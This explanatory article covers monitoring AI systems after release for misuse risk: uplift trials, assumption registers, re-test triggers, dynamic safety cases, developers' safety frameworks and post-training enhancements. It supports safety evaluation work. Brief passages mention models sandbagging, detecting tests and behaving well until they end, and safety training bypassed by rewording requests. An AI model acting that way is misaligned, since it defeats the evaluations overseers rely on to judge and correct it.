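# Monitoring AI Systems After Release as Misuse Methods and the World Change

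## Why a safety evaluation goes out of date after release

Post-deployment monitoring of an AI system is any measurement of the system, its use or its surroundings after it has gone into at least partial operation. A developer, a regulator or an outside researcher may do it, and the work ranges from searching usage records for signs of crime to repeating a pre-release test a year later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the term to the system and the components that interact with it directly. That definition suits questions of reliability, but it is too narrow for misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm, because changes in a model's surroundings alone can make it more dangerous.

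Monitoring follows the pre-deployment evaluation, in which testers examine a model's capabilities and safeguards. A capability is something the model can do when used as effectively as possible, whether or not the developer intended it. Safeguards are measures to stop people from using dangerous capabilities. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests; classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous material; and account bans, which shut out users the developer has caught misusing the model.

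Uplift is the most important measure of misuse risk. It is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other resources available to them. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it without. For biological risks, the real task would be illegal and unsafe, so researchers substitute a harmless one that requires similar skills.

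### What a release decision infers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer uses evaluation results in a risk assessment, which covers whether the model is safe to release and, if so, with what protections. The release decision affects everyone who will use the model for as long as the developer offers it, but the evidence is only that particular testers, over a few weeks and with the tools they had, failed to get dangerous help from the model.

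Model M is a hypothetical general-purpose language model. Its developer offers it through a website and an interface that other companies' software can call, but keeps the trained parameters private. Before release, the developer gives harmless laboratory-planning tasks to 400 people with no training in biology. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use Model M with its safeguards switched off. In the internet-only group, 20 of 200 people (10%) succeed, compared with 24 of 200 (12%) in the Model M group. The measured uplift is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +8. The developer had decided beforehand to count an uplift of 10 points or more as significant help, so it concludes that Model M gives novices no significant help with dangerous biology and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

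That finding depends heavily on the size of the trial. With 50 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −10 to +14, and the developer could not have ruled out an uplift above its own limit. Real studies have had this problem. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that earlier uplift studies mostly found small or statistically insignificant effects. They add that these studies had few participants, who may not have resembled the people of concern, and tested models that newer ones soon overtook. A more recent study of models without safeguards found substantial help on such substitute tasks.

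Frontier developers have also found it harder to conclude that a model is too weak to matter, as the evaluation of Model M did. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that it would give meaningful help with weapons, or had given an early warning that it might. The case for those releases depends on the safeguards, while the case for releasing Model M depends on its weakness, so anything that makes the model stronger could weaken that case.

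### Five conditions behind the inference

Either kind of release decision holds only while certain things remain true:

1. The testers saw the model at its full strength.
2. No later technique makes it stronger.
3. The safeguards hold.
4. The tools and defences in the outside world stay as they were.
5. Users behave as the developer expected.

All five have failed in practice or in research settings. An evaluation may not measure a model at full strength. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which outside groups reportedly used scaffolding to get greater hacking ability out of a model than its pre-deployment evaluation had measured. Scaffolding is software around a model that structures its reasoning, gives it tools or runs several copies together. A model can also do worse in a test than it does elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have so far observed in experiments.

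Techniques discovered after a model's release can make it more capable. OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that many months passed before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its intermediate reasoning before answering. This kind of prompting is a post-training enhancement, a technique that makes a finished model more capable without repeating its main training. Researchers can express the size of an enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. More effort before release can uncover what existing techniques would bring out of a model, as in the scaffolding cases, but a tester in 2020 could not have applied a method that nobody had yet published.

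Researchers have got past safety training just by rewording requests that the model would otherwise have refused. People can discover such weaknesses long after the developer has finished its own tests of the safeguards.

The tools available to AI models have advanced quickly. AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks over many steps, can now operate laboratory equipment and biological design tools. These design tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological molecules. A general-purpose model that knows little biology may therefore give users access to the output of a specialist tool that did not exist when the general-purpose model was evaluated. Evaluations can also depend on defences outside the model. For example, some companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and an evaluation that assumed this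 screening becomes less reliable if the screening lapses.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, users had steered it into posting abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it. Tay was crude by present standards, but it failed because Microsoft guessed wrongly what the public would do with it, and better models do not make users' behavior any easier to predict.

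### Two sources of danger after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most developed early account of why dangers appear after release. It gives two reasons: the pre-deployment evaluation missed some risks, and others arise when someone improves a model already in use.

Safety testing before release misses some risks for four reasons. First, assessment methods are immature, while the range of possible applications is enormous. Second, some risks arise only outside controlled tests, from the model's interactions with other systems, unexpected misuse, or attacks on critical infrastructure that relies on the model. Third, a deceptive model might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Fourth, some harms, including new methods of misuse, take time to develop.

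The point about deception was largely conjecture in 2023. It now has partial support from Bengio and colleagues, who report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, which is enough to make a test misleading, whatever the reason. The complaint about immature methods still largely holds, despite three years of investment. In the same review, Bengio and colleagues find that evaluations still don't reliably measure what models can do, and they warn that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low.

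O'Brien and colleagues describe two ways a model can improve after release. Researchers anywhere may find new ways to build on it, such as connecting it to external tools, setting it up as an agent or automating the search for better prompts. The developer may also ship a series of small updates without putting any of them through the full evaluation. Both kinds of improvement can arrive faster than a new base model, which takes months, so a schedule that ties testing to each new model will miss them.

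They illustrate this with an invented case. After a long period of safe commercial use, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Autonomous agents built on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, become practical, and start-ups package them for ordinary customers. Then journalists discover political operatives using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company had changed only a commercial setting, and a pre-deployment evaluation would probably not have tested for this unless someone had listed the usage limit among the things keeping the model safe.

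In the story, the company puts the old limit back, which is one of several restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections. Their proposals assume that the developer still controls access to the model, so they exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The two sources of danger also apply to open-weight models, but the developer cannot restrict or recall the copies.

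Shevlane and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion some months earlier, writing that evaluation "will often need to continue after deployment". One reason they give is that nobody can foresee how a model will behave among real users, who find new applications and new ways of prompting it. They want developers to watch for such surprises and design new evaluations around them. The other reason is that a model may be updated after release, including through further training or access to new tools. They think a developer should evaluate any update that could raise the risk before launching it, and should repeat the whole process for a large one. Ideally, they say, the developer would keep reassessing the release and could adjust or end it at any time.

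One proposal is to judge whether an update is large by the amount of extra training relative to the original training, or by the improvement on important benchmarks. The training measure would be zero for a new tool or a higher usage limit. Benchmark scores would reflect the tool if the testers let the model use it, but they probably wouldn't reflect the higher limit.

### Change in the model, in its use and in the world

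When people say a model "has become more dangerous," they may mean that the model has changed, that people are using it in new ways, or that the world has changed while the model and its use have stayed the same.

A model can change without outsiders noticing, because a product can keep its name while its contents change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, separate changes to the weights (the model's trained parameters) from changes to the system around them, such as classifiers, standing instructions, tools and the routing of requests between models. They put differences between the chatbot and the programming interface in a further group. One of their examples is the identifier "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept available since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. None of the nine developers they examined published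 enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one in the safety documents. One person scored the developers from public material, and a co-author audited the evidence. The result concerns what outsiders can verify and is not evidence that developers are secretly substituting models. Still, a published evaluation of Model M would be of little use to a regulator who could not tell whether customers were getting Model M.

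The way people use a model can change while the developer's product stays the same. People may share a way of phrasing requests that gets past Model M's refusals, or customers may build their own scaffolding around the model. (If the developer adds the same scaffolding to its product, that is a change in the model's system, and the developer knows when it happened.) The users may also change. Model M's trial covered only novices, and specialists disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient. If trained biologists begin to use Model M for harm, the finding that the developer relied on to release it could still be correct about novices but irrelevant to this risk.

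Change in the world is the easiest of these to overlook. O'Brien and colleagues touch on it when they mention job losses that leave a critical industry more vulnerable. Shevlane and colleagues state directly that a model might use other models released later as tools, or that society might prove less resilient than people had assumed. Suppose that a year after Model M's release, a research group publishes a powerful biological design tool that is free to download but awkward to run. Model M hasn't changed, and people still ask it for the same kind of help with unfamiliar software. When the developer repeats its trial, the internet-only group now succeeds 11% of the time, since few novices can use the new tool unaided, and the Model M group succeeds 24% of the time. Uplift has risen from 2 points to 13, which is past the developer's limit.

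Uplift could also fall while more users succeed. Suppose other companies' models improve and become free to everyone, so that the comparison group reaches 20% and the Model M group 21%. Uplift would then be only one percentage point, even though the share of Model M's users who succeed would have nearly doubled since release. Some companies judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and by that standard Model M would have become safer. A government worried about how many people can do harm would look instead at the 21% success rate.

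## Recording the assumptions and deciding when to test again

The five conditions behind Model M's release can fail at different times, and different people would notice. The developer can track them in an assumption register, a table with one row for each condition. Each row lists the assumption, the evidence for it at release, what would show it to be false, who watches for that evidence, and what the developer will do if it appears.

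Model M's developer has a cheap automated test that draws 200 laboratory-planning questions at random from a large pool. Model M scored 40% on it at release. The developer also paid outside testers to spend 300 hours trying to get past the safeguards.

| Assumption | Evidence at release | What would show it false | Who watches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers saw Model M at full strength | A trial with safeguards off and the best scaffolding the team knew | Outsiders score 50% or more on the automated test with methods that existed at release | The head of evaluations, who reads outside results monthly | Repeat the outsiders' test within two weeks; if the score holds, repeat the 400-person trial |
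| No later technique makes it stronger | Only a margin: the trial's interval ended at +8 points, against a limit of 10 | A score of 50% or more with a newly published technique | A researcher with one day a week to try new techniques | Repeat the trial; run a biology classifier until the result is in |
| The safeguards hold | Outside testers found no general way past them in 300 hours | One method that works across several dangerous subjects | The safeguards team | Fix it within 48 hours or restrict biology answers; then re-test |
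| Outside tools and defences stay as they were | A list of biological design tools and of DNA suppliers that screen orders | A new tool that novices can run with Model M's help; a large supplier that stops screening | A biosecurity specialist, who updates the list quarterly | Repeat the trial with the new tool open to both groups; if screening lapses, reassess the risk |
| Users behave as expected | Early usage data: few trained biologists, almost no unattended agents | Trained biologists appear in misuse cases; unattended agents exceed 5% of use | The misuse investigators | Run a study with trained biologists; lower the usage limits while testing agents |

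Writing the table out exposes how little supports the assumption about later techniques: a margin of two points.

A row is useful only if someone could observe its assumption failing. A monitor can check for a score of 50% on a named test, but "Novices cannot misuse Model M" is too vague to check. The developer should also settle the last column before release, because once customers depend on the model, any restriction costs money and the people deciding have a reason to dispute the evidence.

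The assumptions also depend on each other. Model M went on sale because it seemed too weak to be dangerous, so its developer tested the safeguards only lightly. If a new technique makes the model dangerous, only the safeguards can justify keeping it on sale, and 300 hours of testing may be far too little to rely on them. If the assumption about the model's strength fails, the developer should therefore test the safeguards harder as well as run a new trial.

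### From a threat model to a threshold

The developer needs reasons for choosing the limit of 10 points and the score of 50%. The usual starting point is a threat model, which describes who might cause a particular harm, how, and where an AI system would help. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The largest developers do at least publish their main threat models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

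The analyst works backwards from the harm, choosing an actor, such as a novice with no laboratory training, dividing the route to the harm into stages, and asking where that actor would fail without help. The capability threshold is the ability that would get the actor past those points. In the passages that METR quotes, Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have for a foreseeable path to severe harm.

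Because an actor has to get through every stage, the chances multiply. Suppose a harmless substitute project has four stages and a novice has a 50% chance at each, so about 6% of novices finish. If Model M raises the chance to 80% at one stage, 10% finish. If it does this at all four, 41% finish. A test of one stage would show a gain of 30 points in both cases, but the gain on the whole project would be about 4 points in the first case and 35 in the second. A developer that tests stages separately needs this calculation before it can decide which score is alarming.

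Most published thresholds are described in words, so someone still has to choose a test and a number to represent them. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets the lower of its two biological thresholds at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger that nobody can yet measure becomes at most a research topic, which OpenAI reviews periodically without setting a threshold.

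A threshold for uplift also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When rival models spread, a fixed baseline gives a different result from a current one. In the earlier example of free rivals, Model M's uplift fell to one point against the current baseline. Against the 10% who succeeded without it at release, the 21% success rate is an uplift of 11 points, which is over the limit. But that figure includes successes that users could have had with rival models, so withdrawing Model M would barely reduce the danger. A developer does best to record both figures, since the fixed one tracks the total danger and the current one tracks how much restricting its own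 model could achieve.

### Dates, events and measured values

A trigger is a date, event or measured value, fixed in advance, that requires a new test or a response. The three kinds fail in different ways, so a register should include all three.

With a date trigger, the developer repeats a test at a fixed interval, whether or not anything seems to have happened. This catches slow change that no single event would reveal, such as a year of small improvements in prompting, and an outsider can easily check whether the developer kept to the schedule. However, a dangerous change can go untested for months. If it is equally likely to arrive on any day, a developer that tests every six months will take three months on average to start the test that could reveal it, and six at worst. Scheduled tests also cost money in periods when little changes. Two full trials a year would need 800 participants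 for Model M alone.

An event trigger is a new tool, a new technique or an incident, and it can start a test within days. It works only if someone put the event on the list, someone else noticed it, and both would agree that it counts. Ten improvements that are each too small to count can add up to a large one without starting a test. Most of the expense is in watching for events. Model M's developer pays a researcher to try new techniques and a specialist to follow design tools, and in most weeks neither finds anything.

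A measured-value trigger starts a response when a number crosses a threshold. The number might be a test score, a count of successful attacks on the safeguards or the share of use by unattended agents. The trigger works even if nobody knows why the number moved, but it covers only what the number reflects. For example, if the developer tests the same model with the same scaffolding every week, the score will hardly change, even if outsiders have built much better scaffolding. The test stays informative only if someone updates how it is run.

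Scores also vary by chance. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 40%, Model M would score 47% or more in about one run in 40. A developer that tested weekly and set its trigger at 47% would therefore get more than one false alarm a year. With a trigger of 50%, it would expect fewer than one false alarm in five years, but it would be slower to notice a small, real rise. The developer also wants the trigger well below the score it would consider dangerous, because this margin, called the safety buffer, gives it time to respond.

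OpenAI deals with part of the cost by running automated tests on each model its policy covers, with scores fixed in advance as warning levels. It can then order a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts at misuse or laboratory studies. OpenAI responded to a warning in this way before the release of its model Astra. In August 2026, it judged that Astra might reach its Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher of its two thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its work. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, so its response had begun before the evidence was complete.

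A sensible plan for Model M would be to run the automated test every week with up-to-date scaffolding, the full trial whenever a score or a listed event triggers it, and one full trial a year regardless. The annual trial is there in case the automated test has stopped tracking what novices can do.

### Dynamic safety cases

Unlike a register, which only lists assumptions, a safety case records how they combine. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic version for AI, in which the written argument is linked to indicators and revised when the indicators change.

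For Model M, the main claim might be that releasing the model does not significantly help novices cause biological harm. Two arguments could support it. The first is that the model is too weak to help, which depends on the trial, the absence of stronger techniques and the state of outside tools. The second is that the safeguards would stop anyone from getting the help. The developer links the first argument to the weekly score and the list of design tools, and the second to the record of successful attacks on the safeguards.

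If the score reaches 52% after someone publishes a new kind of scaffolding, the developer marks the claim that no technique makes Model M stronger as unsupported, along with everything that rests on it, including the argument from weakness. The main claim then depends entirely on the safeguards. Anyone reading the case can see that 300 hours of testing is the only support left. The developer must strengthen that evidence, restrict the model, or show with a new trial that the higher-scoring model does not help real novices. Without the links, people could go on citing the old trial result for months.

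The method depends on choosing indicators that change when the danger changes. If Model M's score on planning questions has little to do with success in a laboratory, a case linked to that score will look current but be wrong. Someone also has to decide how to revise the argument, which is harder to automate than alerting people that an indicator has changed.

Developers are still at an early stage with safety cases of any kind. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The paper's guidelines cover training runs rather than models already released.

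### What the developers' frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the clearest schedule. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public. For each model, the report gives evaluation results, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, says this overall assessment makes a Risk Report go further than a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

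An old model therefore comes up for review at least twice a year. But Anthropic does not promise to retest it each time, and a report could repeat an earlier result with a comment on whether it still holds. The policy also provides for extra analyses between reports, but only when a publicly released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, or a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If someone published a technique that made an older public model dangerous, Anthropic could act at once, but its policy would not require an analysis before the next Risk Report.

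Earlier versions set intervals for the testing itself. The first, from September 2023, required testing every three months. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it changed the rule to require a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It said the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that rule with Risk Reports, which explicitly cover released models, but it dropped the only clause that named accumulated enhancements as a reason to test.

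OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties testing to events. It applies to new models and to some changes in existing ones, including allowing customers to train the model further, releasing its weights, adding significant features, and making a small update that turns out to increase capability by an unexpected amount. All of these start with something OpenAI does. For techniques that other people invent, the company promises to follow developments and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no interval. The framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is a reason to reassess.

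In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The six-month review would provide the deadline that the *Preparedness Framework* lacks, although OpenAI could review a report without running a new test.

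These terms may not last. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, though the company still used it to classify Astra two weeks later. OpenAI could use a rewrite to add outside discoveries to the list of events.

In its December 2025 comparison, METR counted Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, then at version 3.0, among the nine policies out of twelve that address how often to evaluate. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. According to METR, policies typically provide for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment. Being among the nine is weak evidence that a company regularly re-tests old models, because METR also counted OpenAI's policy, with its list of events.

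### What nobody thought to list

A register contains only the triggers someone thought of. Model M's register includes unattended agents only because O'Brien and colleagues had already imagined that problem. A critic can fairly object that the worst surprises will be the ones nobody listed, and that a long register may make its owners overconfident. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning prespecified evaluations in 2024, writing that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks".

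Adding rows to the register helps with surprises that resemble old ones. For other surprises, the best available answer is an open-ended review on a fixed date. Reviewers look for changes that the register does not mention. They read a sample of usage records and recent incident reports, ask outside specialists how they would now try to misuse the model, and test the most worrying answers. Each finding becomes a new row with its own trigger. Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover such a review, since each must explain how the company chose its threat models and include any other consideration material to the risk.

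The quality of such reviews matters more than their frequency. Suppose a new danger appears at a random time and each six-monthly review has an even chance of spotting it, independently of earlier reviews. The average delay is nine months, because the first review comes after three months on average and an average of one missed review adds six more. Quarterly reviews of the same quality would cut the delay to four and a half months. But if quarterly reviewers had to hurry and had only a one-in-four chance each time, the delay would be ten and a half months, longer than with six-monthly reviews. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing suggests this loss of quality is a real possibility.

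The open-ended review therefore only partly answers the objection. Reviewers can find a danger that builds up over months and leaves traces, provided they do not all share the developer's blind spots, which is a good reason to include outsiders. But the review does little against a new form of misuse that causes harm within days, which the developer has to notice while it is happening.

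## Re-testing a model when new techniques make it more capable

How long Model M's two-point margin lasts depends on how much later techniques can improve a finished model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated this from published results for fourteen post-training enhancements and put most of the gains on a common scale.

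### Five kinds of enhancement

Enhancements to a model can be sorted into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Tool enhancements teach a model to use an outside resource, such as a web browser. Solution-choice enhancements have the model produce several answers and then pick one. Data enhancements improve the material for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. The kinds overlap, and an agent usually combines prompting, scaffolding and tools.

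| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several lines of action and learns from failures | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
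| Solution choice | A second model that rates 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though fine-tuning on the cleaned science papers used more. Because so little compute is needed, more people can make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01%, which some of the techniques needed, would be $5,000.

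### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, so Davidson and colleagues compare enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
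3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The training has to be compute-optimal throughout, meaning it reaches each level of performance with as little compute as possible. Otherwise C′ will be too high or too low.

The maths example in the table comes from Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. They had a language model attempt each of 7,500 word problems many times, then fine-tuned it into a "verifier" that predicts whether a solution is correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. Using this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had only been fine-tuned on correct answers.

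Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Both models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes. Dividing 175 billion parameters by 6 billion gives about 29. Davidson and colleagues give 26, apparently because the smaller model has closer to 6.7 billion parameters. Both figures are lower bounds, because the small model did better than the large one, and matching it without a verifier would have taken even more training compute. The improvement also required more computation in use, since the system had to write and rate 100 solutions for every answer.

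A later version of the verifier needed a different calculation. The original learned only from final answers, so it gave credit to faulty reasoning that reached the right number by luck. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of the reasoning instead, which raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A larger model, with about 200 times the training compute, scored 72% with the old kind of verifier, while the smaller one scored 52%. So 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then 8 points are worth:

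200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 8, but this estimate depends on a line through only two models. The same formula would give 17 if the extra compute had been worth 15 points, and about 5 if it had been worth 25. Fine-tuning took only about 0.001% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the work of labeling 800,000 steps, which at five seconds each is more than 1,100 hours.

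### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on papers by the techniques' inventors, who had reason to choose tests that favored their work and had often tried only a few model sizes.

Weak baselines are a more serious problem. A compute-equivalent gain can be large because the enhancement works well or because extra compute works badly. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting using results in which the biggest model had received too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. In an appendix, they repeated the estimate with newer models that were probably better trained, and the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless answer. The newer tests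 also involved less mathematics, which explains part of the fall. The appendix is important for anyone using the survey to plan for biology, because laboratory questions may resemble those tests more than they resemble arithmetic. At the other extreme, fitting a curve to the results for cleaned science papers combined with majority voting gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausible.

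Many of the gains are also narrow. The model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine had a translation system too, but it hardly improved at translation. The measure does not work at all for some agents, such as the chemistry agent that Boiko and colleagues connected to laboratory equipment in 2023, because no amount of extra training would let a language model operate the equipment without that connection.

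Nobody knows how the gains from different techniques combine. If they multiplied, three techniques with a gain of 10 each would give a combined gain of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues suspected the true figure would be much lower, but few studies had tested techniques both separately and together. This gap matters because someone trying hard to misuse a model would use more than one technique.

The survey supports the conclusion that, on tasks that suit them, techniques that need little compute can improve a model as much as training it with several times the compute, and sometimes tens of times. It gives no figure for Model M's laboratory planning, so the developer would have to measure the gain there.

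### Two rules for evaluators, and a safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do, because better enhancements will probably follow.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to testing with the best enhancements: the highest system settings, the best scaffolding then available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model for the test, since outsiders could do the same.

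Treating the result as a lower bound is harder in practice, because a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for later enhancements with a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks.

For Model M, suppose the developer judges a score of 60% on its automated test to be dangerous and starts protection at 50%. Suppose also that its other models show that five times the training compute adds 10 points. The buffer is then worth a factor of 5. If new enhancements bring a steady gain of 3 times a year, the model will use up the buffer in:

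ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

The re-test and the response must both fit within this period of about 17½ months, which starts when Model M passes 50%, whether or not anyone has noticed. Suppose the developer relied on its annual trial alone and the model passed 50% the day after one ended. The developer would wait 12 months for the next trial, spend three months running it and take two more to put stronger safeguards in place. That comes to 17 months, which leaves about two weeks to spare.

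Small changes to the assumptions would break this plan. If gains were 5 times a year, the buffer would last only 12 months. If the original testers had overlooked an existing technique worth a factor of 2, the true buffer would be a factor of 2.5, which would last 10 months at gains of 3 times a year. Poor testing at release therefore leaves less time than the developer thinks.

Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer, and less exhaustive testing, if it monitors how customers use the model and responds to risky enhancements, for instance by restricting features or the number of requests. The calculation is consistent with this as long as gains are gradual. With gains of 3 times a year, a total delay of 17 months requires a buffer of 3^(17/12), or about 4.7. If monitoring shortened the delay to five months, a buffer of about 1.6 would be enough. But the developer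 can monitor only what passes through its own service, so it may not see enhancements to an open-weight or stolen model. Eli and Joel, two researchers who worked on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, point out that any assessment of such a model should take later enhancements into account.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that gains arrive at a steady rate. Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly enhancements improve and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. Real gains are irregular. The gain from step-by-step prompting, for example, became available to all of GPT-3's users at once. Some techniques help only models above a certain size, while others, such as taking the most common of many answers, may be one-time gains that leave little to improve. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than 5 on the tests where they did well,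 so a single technique suited to laboratory planning could use up Model M's whole buffer on the day someone published it. A buffer gives the developer time to respond to gradual improvement, but the developer depends on event triggers and a restriction that is ready to apply when capability jumps.

### Newer evidence on what tests miss

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation would have found. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes how the testers elicited those capabilities.

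The largest enhancement since the 2023 survey is probably reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. They are uncertain, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, so reasoning training helps with a wider range of tasks than many earlier techniques. A developer normally releases a reasoning model as a new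 product and evaluates it as one, but anyone with enough skill and computing power could add reasoning training to an open-weight model after its release.

A user can also get more out of a model just by letting it work longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. The study, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran six models on five benchmarks and added existing results from two sets of hacking tasks. On the five benchmarks, each model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. When its working record grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in one of the experiment's two versions it learned whether each answer was correct.

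Larger token budgets substantially improved results in hacking, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and computer tasks, though some benchmarks gained much less. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. On two longer simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

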